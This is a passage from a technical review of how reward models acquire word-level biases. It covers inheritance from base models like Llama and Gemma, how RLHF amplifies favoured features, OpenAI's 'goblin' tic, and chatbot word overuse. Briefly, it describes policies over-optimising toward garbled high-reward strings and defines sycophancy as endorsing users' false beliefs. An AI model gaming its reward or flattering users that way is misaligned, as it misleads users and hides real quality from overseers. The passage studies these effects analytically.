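Christian and colleagues suggest that this explanation is likely but don't test it. The hostile associations could also come from the text the base model was originally trained on. Because the Skywork pairs are public, one could count how often each word appears in only the chosen or only the rejected answer, as a reader of Riggs and Brinkmann's work did for web addresses. One could also add a mention of someone's religion or ethnicity to harmless full answers. If the score fell by about as much as the counts predict, that would support the explanation and show that the problem extends beyond one-word answers.

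### Asking for the better answer

Developers ask raters which response is better and hardly ever which is worse. Christian and colleagues also suggest that this may make reward models more sensitive to differences among positive words than among negative ones. They consider this a safety problem, because a reward model that steers an assistant away from harmful answers has to distinguish well among bad responses.

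Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a rater who prefers A to B with probability $\sigma(r_A - r_B)$ should name B as the worse answer with the same probability. The hypothesis therefore depends on people answering "which is better?" and "which is worse?" inconsistently, as they do in the holiday experiments that the researchers cite.

For example, one answer to a medical question might be warm and insightful but include a careless remark about doses, and the other might be dull and safe. When asked for the better answer, raters might look for merits and choose the warm one 55% of the time. When asked for the worse answer, they might look for faults and also choose the warm one 55% of the time. The first set of labels would put the warm answer 0.20 ahead, and the second would put it 0.20 behind. One could test whether this happens by collecting both kinds of label for the same pairs and training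 a reward model on each.

The existing evidence for the hypothesis is weak. Scores varied more among positive words than negative ones when the prompt asked for the greatest or best thing, but those prompts call for positive words. The pattern reversed on average when the prompt asked for the worst thing. If labels for the better answer had made the models generally insensitive to negative wording, we would expect scores to vary less among negative words on that prompt too.

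## How much of the bias comes from the base model?

A reward model's network has already learned a lot about words before training on preference pairs begins. *Skywork-Reward*, for example, started with two existing chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, and replaced only the final layer of each with a new, randomly initialized one. All the earlier layers came from Meta or Google. If the two companies' models represent "love" and "freedom" differently, training on the same 80,000 pairs could lead to different scores for these words.

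Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derived a formula that shows how this can happen. Suppose that training changes only the new output layer, and write $h(x,y)$ for the network's internal state after it has read prompt $x$ and response $y$. One training step on a pair with chosen response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ then changes the score of any other response $y'$ to a prompt $x'$ by

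$$\Delta r(x',y') = \eta\, g\,\big\langle h(x',y'),\; h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\big\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the pair wrongly, and the angle brackets measure how closely the two lists of numbers align. Training on the pair changes the scores of "freedom" and "love" even if neither word appears in it, by amounts that depend on how the base model represents them. With invented alignments of 0.6 for "freedom" and 0.2 for "love", the step raises the score of "freedom" three times as much as that of "love". In another base model, the alignments could be reversed. Developers usually train the rest of the network too, so the internal states also change, but training starts from the base model's internal states.

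### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* looks for such differences using two groups of words from a dictionary compiled by psychologists. Agency words, such as "freedom", "success" and "ability", concern individual goals. Communion words, such as "love", "family" and "friendship", concern relationships. Words from either group can be good answers to a question about the best thing ever.

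The researchers used the same ten reward models as the original Oxford study, six built on Llama and four on Gemma. They scored the nouns from both groups as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best or greatest thing and half for the worst. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the negative prompts.

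The effect sizes (Cohen's $d$) were 0.40 to 0.43, which the researchers call medium. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a random rank from the family with the higher average would be higher than one from the other family about 61% of the time. The families also differ in model size, since the largest models all start from Gemma. But three developers contributed models from both families, which makes it less likely that the difference between families comes from the developers' data or methods.

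Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, the Gemma-based models averaged five communion words (about relationships) and no agency words (about achievement). The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, so they favored agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models.

Unlike most claims of bias, this kind of comparison also doesn't require anyone to decide how good an answer "love" is. If two reward models learn from the same pairs and still rank the same words differently, at least one of them doesn't match the preferences of the people who labelled those pairs.

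The researchers repeated the analysis with words for five moral concerns. On positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about care, loyalty and sanctity lower. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the differences kept the same direction when the prompt asked for the worst thing. If the models were only judging how well a word answers the question, these differences should have reversed, as they did for agency and communion. At least one of the families therefore seems to score some of these words higher or lower regardless of the question, which is closer to a lexical bias in the strict sense.

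### The same split in the base models

If the reward models inherited the split, the language models they started from should have it too. The researchers took 82 of the nouns, each a single token for both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and measured the probability each model assigned to them as answers. Llama ranked agency words higher on positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed on negative prompts. This held for both the chat versions and the pretrained versions, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

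To compare the two models over their whole shared vocabulary, the researchers turned the difference between them into a reward. This uses a standard result about RLHF. If training starts from a model $\pi_1$ and uses a reward $r$ with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_1(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

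$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The log ratio is called an implicit reward. Researchers can calculate it for any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as $\pi_1$ and Llama as $\pi_2$, it is the reward that would have turned Gemma into Llama.

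In practice, very rare tokens spoil the ranking. Suppose that Gemma gives some meaningless fragment a probability of $10^{-12}$ and Llama gives it $10^{-8}$. The log ratio is 9.2, although neither model would ever produce the fragment. If "Freedom" goes from 10% in Gemma to 50% in Llama, the log ratio is only 1.6. The researchers therefore multiply the log ratio by the token's average probability in the two models:

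$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(\pi_1 + \pi_2)\,\log\frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1}$$

"Freedom" now scores 0.48 in this example, and the fragment scores about 0.00000005. The weighted score measures how visible a difference between the two models would be in their answers, and is no longer exactly the reward from the formula above.

To check that the score finds real differences, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "hierarchy" and "obedience", and compared it with the original. The weighted score ranked all ten words at the top. Some of the alternative formulas also did, but the plain log ratio did not.

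For the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" ranked first out of 85,517 shared tokens in the comparison of Gemma 2 2B with Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" ranked second to last, just above a formatting marker for bold text. The researchers then compared all three sizes of Gemma 2 with Llama 3 models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. In all 21 comparisons, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", which was always among the bottom two tokens. "Freedom" was among the highest in 17.

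The gap between the two words grew with model size, which the researchers take as a sign that the difference is robust. But the gap would also grow if larger models gave the same top answer a higher probability. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 50% and "Love" 30%. A small Gemma model that gives them 10% and 60% produces a gap of 0.79, while a large one that gives them 1% and 95% produces a gap of 1.72, even though "Love" is the more likely word in both Gemma models.

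### Different base models, same pairs

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that the researchers trained themselves, starting from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They trained both with the same settings and the same roughly 77,000 Skywork pairs, saving a copy of each every 1,000 steps. On the question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based model again ranked agency words higher, and the Gemma-based model ranked communion words higher.

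The gap was widest at the first saved copy, after each model had trained on about 16,000 pairs. It narrowed over the next few copies and then stayed about the same for the rest of the training. Both models moved towards each other. The Gemma-based model raised "choice" and lowered "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based one raised "families" and "marriages" and lowered "accuracy" and "decision". So training on human comparisons reduced the models' initial difference on these words but did not remove it.

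The researchers also trained models on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, Unified Feedback. The amount of data mattered much more than its source. Offsetting the gap between Llama and Gemma took about 100,000 pairs, more than the entire Skywork dataset. Each model went through its data twice, so models with more pairs also trained for longer. But the gap in the Skywork run stopped narrowing well before the end, which suggests that more steps on the same pairs would not have closed it.

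The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did. The gap between it and the other two reward models did not narrow during training on the Skywork pairs, and it remained after training on 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

The researchers also tested a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model from the developer of the "miraculous" model. The developer had trained both on more than 630,000 preference pairs before adding the Skywork data, yet the gap between them was large. The researchers acknowledge that the developer's method may have preserved this gap, because it keeps the base model's original output layer and penalises changes that would damage its ability to write text. The result is therefore not clear evidence that the base model's influence persists despite a huge amount of preference data. The researchers' own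 runs, which trained only a small set of added weights (low-rank adaptation), may have a milder version of the same problem. Training the whole network might have moved the models further from their starting points.

According to the researchers, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025), a concurrent study of how language models change during RLHF, found a similar pattern. The differences between base models were largest at the start, then shrank but did not disappear.

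The highest-scoring tokens in the controlled runs also help explain some of the odd words from the original study. After 1,000 steps, the top five tokens of the Gemma-based model were forms of "sonder", "starlight" and "stardust", and at the end they were forms of "wonder", "sonder" and "possibility". The "miraculous" model, which also starts from Gemma 2 2B, gave high scores to "sonder" and "wonder" too. Neither word was in the top five of the Llama-based or Qwen-based model, although all three models learned from the same pairs. If the high score for "sonder" came only from a chance pattern in the Skywork pairs, we would expect to see it with other base models too, unless the word isn't a single token in their vocabularies.

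Early in the Llama-based run, the top five tokens included the adjectives "unlimited" and "satisfying". By the end, both had dropped out, and the top five included "LOVE", "LIFE" and "imagination". This is only one run and a few tokens, but here more training on human comparisons lowered the ranking of words that were the wrong part of speech.

### Reading the score from the model's own probabilities

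The way a model produces its score also affects how much it depends on particular words. An explicit reward model has a separate output layer, like the ten in the Oxford study. But one can also train a language model on preference pairs and use its own probabilities as the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the trained model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same model before training. The comparison of Gemma and Llama used the same log ratio, but between two different models. Razin and colleagues call a model used this way an implicit reward model. They compared implicit with explicit reward models, using the same data, base models and training rule for both.

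In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four answers that expressed agreement, which were always the chosen ones, and four that expressed disagreement. After training, both explicit and implicit reward models ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still ranked all of them correctly, but the implicit models almost always ranked disagreement above agreement. They were right only about 2% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

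This can happen because a language model's probabilities for the next token have to add up to 1. If training makes "Yes" more likely at the start of an answer, other words must become less likely, and much of that drop may fall on words that would fit equally well, such as "Sure". An answer that begins with "Sure" then loses reward, although it means the same thing. An explicit model's scores don't have to add up to a fixed total. If its base model represents the two answers similarly, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

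This experiment was an extreme case, with only eight training answers. Razin and colleagues also trained both kinds on realistic chat data (UltraFeedback), starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average accuracy of each kind.

| Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
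| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

The explicit models did better on chat in either wording, but they lost more accuracy than the implicit ones when the wording changed. Razin and colleagues argue that new pairs from the same dataset already test how a model handles different wording, since they resemble the training pairs in meaning but not in wording. The results were clearer after training on mathematics. Both kinds of model reached about 97% on similar problems, but on another set of mathematical answers the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%.

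Several tests of reward models include chat models whose probabilities serve as the score, such as Zephyr in the experiments on exclamation marks and five of the models in the study of African American Language. We should be cautious about applying these results to explicit reward models, which seem to depend less on exact wording. But the drop from 75.2% to 66.5% shows that exact wording affects explicit models too.

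### Familiar styles in full answers

The results on agency and communion so far concern single words. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used full answers in *RewardBench 2* to test whether reward models favour text written by their own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight chat models and had reward models with different base models rank them. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in quality can't explain why one family of reward models ranked a particular chat model's answers higher than another family did.

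Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu (a chat model that the Allen Institute for AI made from Llama) each ranked the answers of their own base model or its close relatives slightly higher than the other reward models did. This was still true when the researchers separated the reward models by training data. But the data also had an effect, since reward models trained on preference pairs that included Tulu's answers ranked Tulu's answers higher.

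Fein and colleagues measured style on a continuous scale. They took 4,800 answers written by 24 language models and calculated how probable each answer was according to ten chat models. For each chat model, they subtracted the median of the other nine, so a high value means the answer is more typical of that model than of the others. They correlated these values with the scores of five reward models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to 1% of the variance in the ranking of scores, but some were much larger.

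| Reward model | Correlation with the style of its own base model | Correlation with the style of Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | −0.05 | 0.37 |
| DeBERTa | not tested | 0.18 |

All five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B most, although none of them started from it. The smallest Skywork model even gave slightly lower scores to answers typical of its own base model. These results are hard to explain as biases inherited from the base model. Fein and colleagues suggest that the bias comes from the preference data instead, because the public datasets contain many answers from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families.

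The correlations may also arise because Qwen2.5-7B assigns relatively high probabilities to clear, well-organised answers, which a reward model should score higher. The analysis doesn't hold answer quality fixed, so the correlations show that scores vary with style but not that this variation is unjustified. Malik and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that the base model affects how full answers are scored, and the effect it found was small.

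### What is left for human data to explain

In the original Oxford data, the choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently two reward models rank the vocabulary. That figure includes the effects of whatever else varied with the base model, and the base model's contribution was small once the study took leaderboard rank into account. The controlled runs avoid this problem, but they cover only three small base models and mostly one pair of word groups.

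A test in *RewardBench 2* also helps separate the base model's influence from that of the training data. It uses questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and the score gap between correct answers, such as "red" and "green", is no larger than the gap between correct and wrong answers. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from several base models on two datasets, separately and combined, and reported the best run of each kind.

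| Base model | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 56.1 | 57.5 | 60.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 71.1 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.4 | 56.0 | 87.6 |

Changing only the base model shifts the score by 13 to 27 points, while changing only the data shifts it by from 4.5 points for Tulu to almost 32 for Qwen. Neither factor dominates, and the effect of one depends on the other. The score mixes accuracy with arbitrary preferences among correct answers, so we can't tell how much of each difference is lexical bias. Accuracy itself also depends on the base model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), some base models beat the Llama model in their size group by up to about 14% on RewardBench.

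If Llama, Gemma and Qwen had all learned to favor warm words from similar internet text, that shared bias would cancel out in these comparisons, as would a shared penalty for the wrong part of speech. The high rank of "love" in nearly all of the Oxford models could therefore come from human comparisons, the question itself or something the base models have in common.

The influence of the base model is also hard to separate fully from that of human data. The reward models in these experiments started from chat models, which had already been trained to give people more useful answers, so some of the bias they inherited may have come from that training. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already differed on agency and communion, so that difference must at least partly predate the chat training.

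None of these experiments measured emotional tone directly. "Love" is more emotional than "success", but "neighbors" is also a communion word, and "freedom", from the other group, can be as stirring as any communion word. The suspicion that the preference for common words comes from the base model is also untested. Both questions would be fairly easy to answer, since the Oxford researchers have published the saved copies of their reward models. One could use the Llama-based, Gemma-based and Qwen-based versions to score the words in a sentiment lexicon, then check whether the preference for positive words differs between them and whether it grows or shrinks as they learn from more human comparisons.

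## Do these biases reach the trained assistant?

A reward model's bias affects users only if training passes it on to the assistant. Researchers have shown that a planted bias towards bold text and lists carries over into trained policies, and OpenAI has described how a reward helped increase ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin". The evidence is less clear for words such as "nuanced" and "underscore", because assistants may pick up much of their vocabulary before training with a reward model begins.

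### How a reward changes the odds of a word

How often a trained policy gives a response depends on how likely the response was at the start and on how highly the reward model scores it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the ideal outcome of RLHF with a KL penalty as

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x(\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

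This is the formula used to compare Gemma and Llama, with $\pi_{\text{base}}$ as the policy before training. In that comparison, $\beta$ was the strength of the penalty, but here it is the inverse, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and more pressure to score highly.

For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z_x(\beta)$ cancels out and leaves

$$\frac{\pi_\beta(a \mid x)}{\pi_\beta(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(a \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(b \mid x)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}$$

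Suppose the odds of $a$ against $b$ start at 1 to 100 and $a$ scores higher. The table shows how the odds change with two reward gaps from the small model that produced the "miraculous" ranking.

| Reward gap | Where it comes from | Odds at β = 10 | Odds at β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.016 | "miraculous" over "miracle" | 1 to 85 | 1 to 20 |
| 0.281 | "LOVE" over "Love" | 1 to 6 | 16 billion to 1 |

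Both values of $\beta$ are realistic. Zhang and colleagues trained with a penalty of 0.1 in one method and a starting penalty of 0.01 in another, which correspond to $\beta$ values of 10 and 100. Real training usually stops long before it reaches the ideal outcome, so odds of 16 billion to 1 are unlikely in practice.

At $\beta = 10$, the reward gap between "miraculous" and "miracle" makes hardly any difference. Ungrammatical sentences also start from much worse odds than 1 to 100, because chat models rarely write them. If the odds are 1 to a million, the ungrammatical version needs a reward 1.38 higher to become as likely as the grammatical one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, spelling errors and doubled words lowered the reward, so these errors would become even rarer.

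The garbled strings from the Oxford gradient search are a harder case, because some of them scored very highly. Suppose such a string scores 5 points more than a fluent answer, but the policy is $10^{35}$ times as likely to write the fluent one. At $\beta = 10$, the odds still favor the fluent answer by about 19 trillion to 1. At $\beta = 20$, where the penalty is half as strong, they favor the garbled string by about 270 million to 1, so the penalty keeps text fluent only if it is strong enough.

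Another obstacle in practice is that the optimiser learns from responses the policy has written, and the policy would never write this string by chance. Training would have to get there gradually, through responses that each score higher than the last and are likely enough to appear. A policy that drifts this way is over-optimised, meaning its rewards keep rising while its answers get worse.

A word that fits in many places doesn't face this obstacle. Suppose that an assistant picks "wonderful" over "good" a quarter of the time, and that "wonderful" has a reward lead of only 0.016. One round of training at $\beta = 10$ raises its share to 28%. If the developers start each new round from the result of the last, ten rounds raise it to 62%. No single answer would look strange, but the assistant would have a noticeable habit. This assumes that a word adds as much reward to a full answer as it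 does on its own, which may not be true.

The formula also shows that a base model can influence the assistant twice, through the reward model and through the policy's starting odds. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* infers from the highest-scoring tokens that differences between Gemma-based and Llama-based reward models will show up in the assistants trained with them. If a Gemma policy is six times as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and its reward model scores "Love" 0.2 higher, the odds at $\beta = 10$ become 44 to 1. With the same reward model, a policy that starts with the opposite odds ends up favoring "Love" by only 1.2 to 1. Zhang and colleagues note that standard advice is to build the policy and the reward model on the same base model, which makes it more likely that both favor the same word.

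### Which features spread

Shapira and colleagues also derive how quickly a feature spreads as the pressure increases. Let $g$ be 1 for a response that has the feature, such as the word "wonderful", and 0 for one that doesn't. Then

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] = \operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_\beta}(g, r)$$

The left side is the rate at which the feature's frequency changes. The right side is the covariance between the feature and the reward among the responses that the policy gives at that value of $\beta$. It is positive if responses with the feature tend to score higher. For a feature that is either present or absent, it equals

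$$p\,(1-p)\,(\bar r_1 - \bar r_0)$$

where $p$ is the share of responses with the feature, and $\bar r_1$ and $\bar r_0$ are the average rewards with and without it.

Rare features therefore spread slowly at first, and a feature that the policy never uses can't spread at all. In the example with a gap of 0.281, the higher-scoring response gains ground about 12 times as fast at odds of 1 to 6 as it did at 1 to 100.

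Because only the averages matter, a word can also become more common without earning any reward itself. If thorough answers score higher and tend to contain "furthermore", the policy will write "furthermore" more often, even if deleting the word from an answer leaves the score unchanged. An assistant's increased use of a word after RLHF therefore doesn't prove that its reward model has a lexical bias.

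The direction of the effect can reverse as the pressure grows. Suppose that answers without a compliment all score 0. Of the answers with one, 90% score −0.5 and 10% score 1, so compliments lower the average by 0.35. At $\beta = 1$, the odds of a compliment fall by 18%. At $\beta = 10$, they rise about 2,200-fold, because the few high-scoring answers receive nearly all the probability. An average effect measured from counterfactual pairs could therefore predict the wrong direction under strong pressure. Such a reversal is possible with scores like those in the Oxford token search, where a few tokens scored far above the rest.

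Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on agreement with mistaken users, not on wording. They had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreeing answers scored higher on average, and less common on the others.

### From preference pairs to a trained policy

Zhang and colleagues came closest to following a bias through every step, by training policies with reward models into which they had deliberately introduced preferences for bold text and lists.

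In the first experiment, the starting policy, the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. A reward model scored them, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a preference pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO). The researchers repeated this with four reward models: one with a planted preference for bold text, one with a planted preference for lists, one with both and one with neither. They counted how many of each policy's answers to a standard set of questions contained bold text or lists.

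All four policies used both kinds of formatting more than the original assistant, which already used a lot. The reward model with extra bold pairs led to heavier use of bold text, so the planted bias reached the policy. But formatting also increased with the reward model that had no planted bias, even though that model was nearly neutral about lists. Under the covariance rule, lists may have spread because the answers containing them were also longer or more complete and scored higher for that reason.

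The second experiment compared this procedure with two online methods, in which the policy generates new answers during training for the reward model to score. These were a repeated form of DPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used RLHF algorithm. The researchers started from a version of Llama 3 with milder formatting tendencies and gave each method the same number of prompts.

Both online methods led to more formatting than ordinary DPO. The repeated form of DPO produced about as much formatting after its first 20,000 prompts as ordinary DPO did after all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues think online methods exploit a bias more efficiently because they keep exploring and adapting to new answers. The researchers also replaced the reference model after each round of the repeated form, so the KL penalty applied only to changes since the previous round, as in the example with "wonderful".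 This may have added to the effect.

A bias towards formatting probably passes easily to the trained assistant, because a policy can add bold text or a list to almost any answer and the reward model can reward it almost every time. The word "sonder" fits far fewer answers. A stock opening such as "Great question!" fits nearly all of them, so it would probably behave more like formatting.

### The goblins

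The best-documented case involving particular words comes from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation, and OpenAI started to look for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming at the time.

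With GPT-5.4, they became much more frequent. This time OpenAI noticed that many of them appeared in responses to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles ChatGPT offered. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By those figures, mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

The instructions for this personality were to be playful and to treat the world as complex and strange. They explain part of the difference, because goblins suit that style. But OpenAI also suspected the training, because the habit had grown from one model to the next. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare responses from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with responses to the same task that did not. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher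 scores to the responses with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions, though from a much lower level. The ideal formula for RLHF can't produce this because it treats every prompt separately, so a reward for one prompt leaves the answers to all others unchanged. But a real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a habit learned in one setting can carry over to another.

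OpenAI describes a second route. Developers often use one model's responses as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the answers it sees. Some of the playful responses that earned high rewards contained goblins. When such responses became training examples, the next model learned the habit by imitation, even without the reward. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had also become tics, but most uses of "frog" were appropriate.

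OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. It never had a Nerdy setting but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did.

OpenAI therefore instructed Codex never to mention these creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the prompt, and the public learned of it when OpenAI posted the prompt on GitHub, days before it explained the cause.

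The case shows that a reward can help spread a word far beyond the setting in which the reward applied. It is weaker evidence about reward models as defined here, because OpenAI doesn't say that the Nerdy reward was learned from human comparisons. The reward could equally have come from a language model that graded responses against a written description of the personality.

We also can't tell whether the reward favoured the word itself. The audit compared natural responses, and those that mentioned goblins were probably more playful in other ways. If the reward was for playfulness, goblins could have spread by association, much like "furthermore" in thorough answers. The 76.2% figure is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the difference in reward was. All of this also comes from the company's own account, which gives percentage increases but not how common the words were to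 begin with.

### Overused words before and after preference training

Mentioning goblins is a rare habit, but chatbots also overuse many ordinary words, in many languages. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares human and machine text. In English, "emphasize" appears 16 times in the human text and 5,180 times in the machine text, while "captivated" appears once in the human text and 94 times in the machine text. These counts show that chatbots overuse the words, but not which stage of training is responsible.

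Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words, including "delves" and "underscores", that ChatGPT overused and that had become much more common in medical abstracts since 2020 for no obvious reason. They then measured how predictable abstracts written by people and by ChatGPT were to two versions of Llama 2, with lower scores meaning more predictable text. For the base version, the scores were about equal (1.62 for people and 1.63 for ChatGPT). For the chat version, which had gone through fine-tuning and RLHF, ChatGPT's abstracts scored lower (0.89) than human ones (1.05). Some later step in training had made ChatGPT's style more predictable to the model, but the result doesn't show whether the overused words contributed to the difference or whether it came from fine-tuning or RLHF.

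Their later study, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, found 814 words that the Llama assistant used significantly more often than its base model when continuing medical abstracts. The assistant also used 813 of them more often than the people who wrote the original abstracts. The list includes 28 of 32 words that earlier research had described as typical of chatbots. A few entries look accidental. "Radar", for instance, is on the list because several abstracts were about radar and, of the two models, only the assistant stayed on topic.

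Juzek and Ward consider learning from human feedback the most plausible cause, since raters slightly preferred abstracts with more of the overused words. But that preference doesn't easily explain "nuanced", which had the largest increase of all and which raters seem to have disliked. When the version with more of the overused words contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after the fact and suggest that the word may have stood out to participants.

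Some developers of open models publish a copy after each stage of training, so researchers can separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) did this after asking 105 language models to respond in one word to prompts such as "Name a tree" and "Pick a word". For "Pick a word", 46% of all answers were "serendipity".

The table follows one open model, OLMo 3.1 with 32 billion parameters, through its training. The last column shows how often the model gave the 105 models' most common answer across 96 such questions.

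| After which stage | Picks "serendipity" | Gives the most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0% | 23% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 54% |
| DPO | 7% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2% | 57% |

The word appeared with supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made it rarer. Most of the change in the other answers also came from supervised fine-tuning, both in this model and in two smaller ones. Part of that change is just the base model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh compared the probabilities of the most popular answers, the base models already ranked the most common one first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have strengthened existing preferences.

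"Serendipity" resembles the words at the top of the Oxford rankings because it is a noun with a pleasant meaning. But a reward for such words can't explain why OLMo used it less after DPO and reinforcement learning. A preference for common words doesn't explain its popularity either, since it ranked 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 different words that the models picked. The two smaller models never chose it in 50 attempts at any stage, so the changes in its use may be specific to the larger model. Parikh also points out that one-word answers don't measure tone or style.

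Opinions seem to follow a similar pattern. *Value Drifts* (2025), which tracked models' stances on various topics, reports that models acquired these stances during supervised fine-tuning and that DPO, PPO and a third method of preference training hardly changed them. This would follow from the covariance rule if the responses in those runs rarely differed in stance, or if stance had little to do with the reward.

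Reward models could still contribute to these biases despite these findings, because the examples used in fine-tuning often come from other assistants. If a reward makes one model use a word more often, a model trained on its answers can learn the same habit, as happened with the goblins. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work that traced one story cliché, a character called Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the training data of an open model. It also cites a study that found, contrary to Parikh's result, that supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. The results may differ because that study measured differences in meaning rather than in single words.

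Open models may also be a poor guide to commercial ones. *Not X, but When* (2026) measures a sentence pattern that chatbots overuse in Mandarin. Models available through online services, including commercial ones, used it 2.4 to 8.7 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.9 in human text. The researchers then tested 12 smaller open models at different stages of training, including some that had gone through DPO. Ten of them used the pattern less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and none exceeded 1.4. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO were not enough to bring these models up to the online models' rates. The higher rates could come from the online models' size, their training examples or stronger optimisation against a reward, but outsiders can't tell which because developers of commercial models publish too little about their training.

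## Are these biases a form of sycophancy?

Most of the biases described so far are not sycophancy in the narrow sense, because they don't depend on what the user believes. Someone who asks "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" hasn't stated an opinion, so a high score for "love" or "miraculous" can't be a reward for agreeing with them. This is less clear for warm wording in full answers, where tone, praise and agreement often occur together.

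### Agreement and praise

Shapira and colleagues define sycophancy narrowly, as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. In one of their examples, a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and guesses that it does. A reply that begins "Yes, you're basically right" is sycophantic. The definition excludes mistakes that a model would make even without any hint of the user's opinion.

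Other researchers use "sycophancy" more broadly, to include emotional validation, uncritical moral approval or undeserved praise for the user's work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, 2023) apply it to any case where a model seeks human approval in unwanted ways. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, 2025) identify five main ways of measuring sycophancy and point out that current research doesn't check how people perceive the models' answers.

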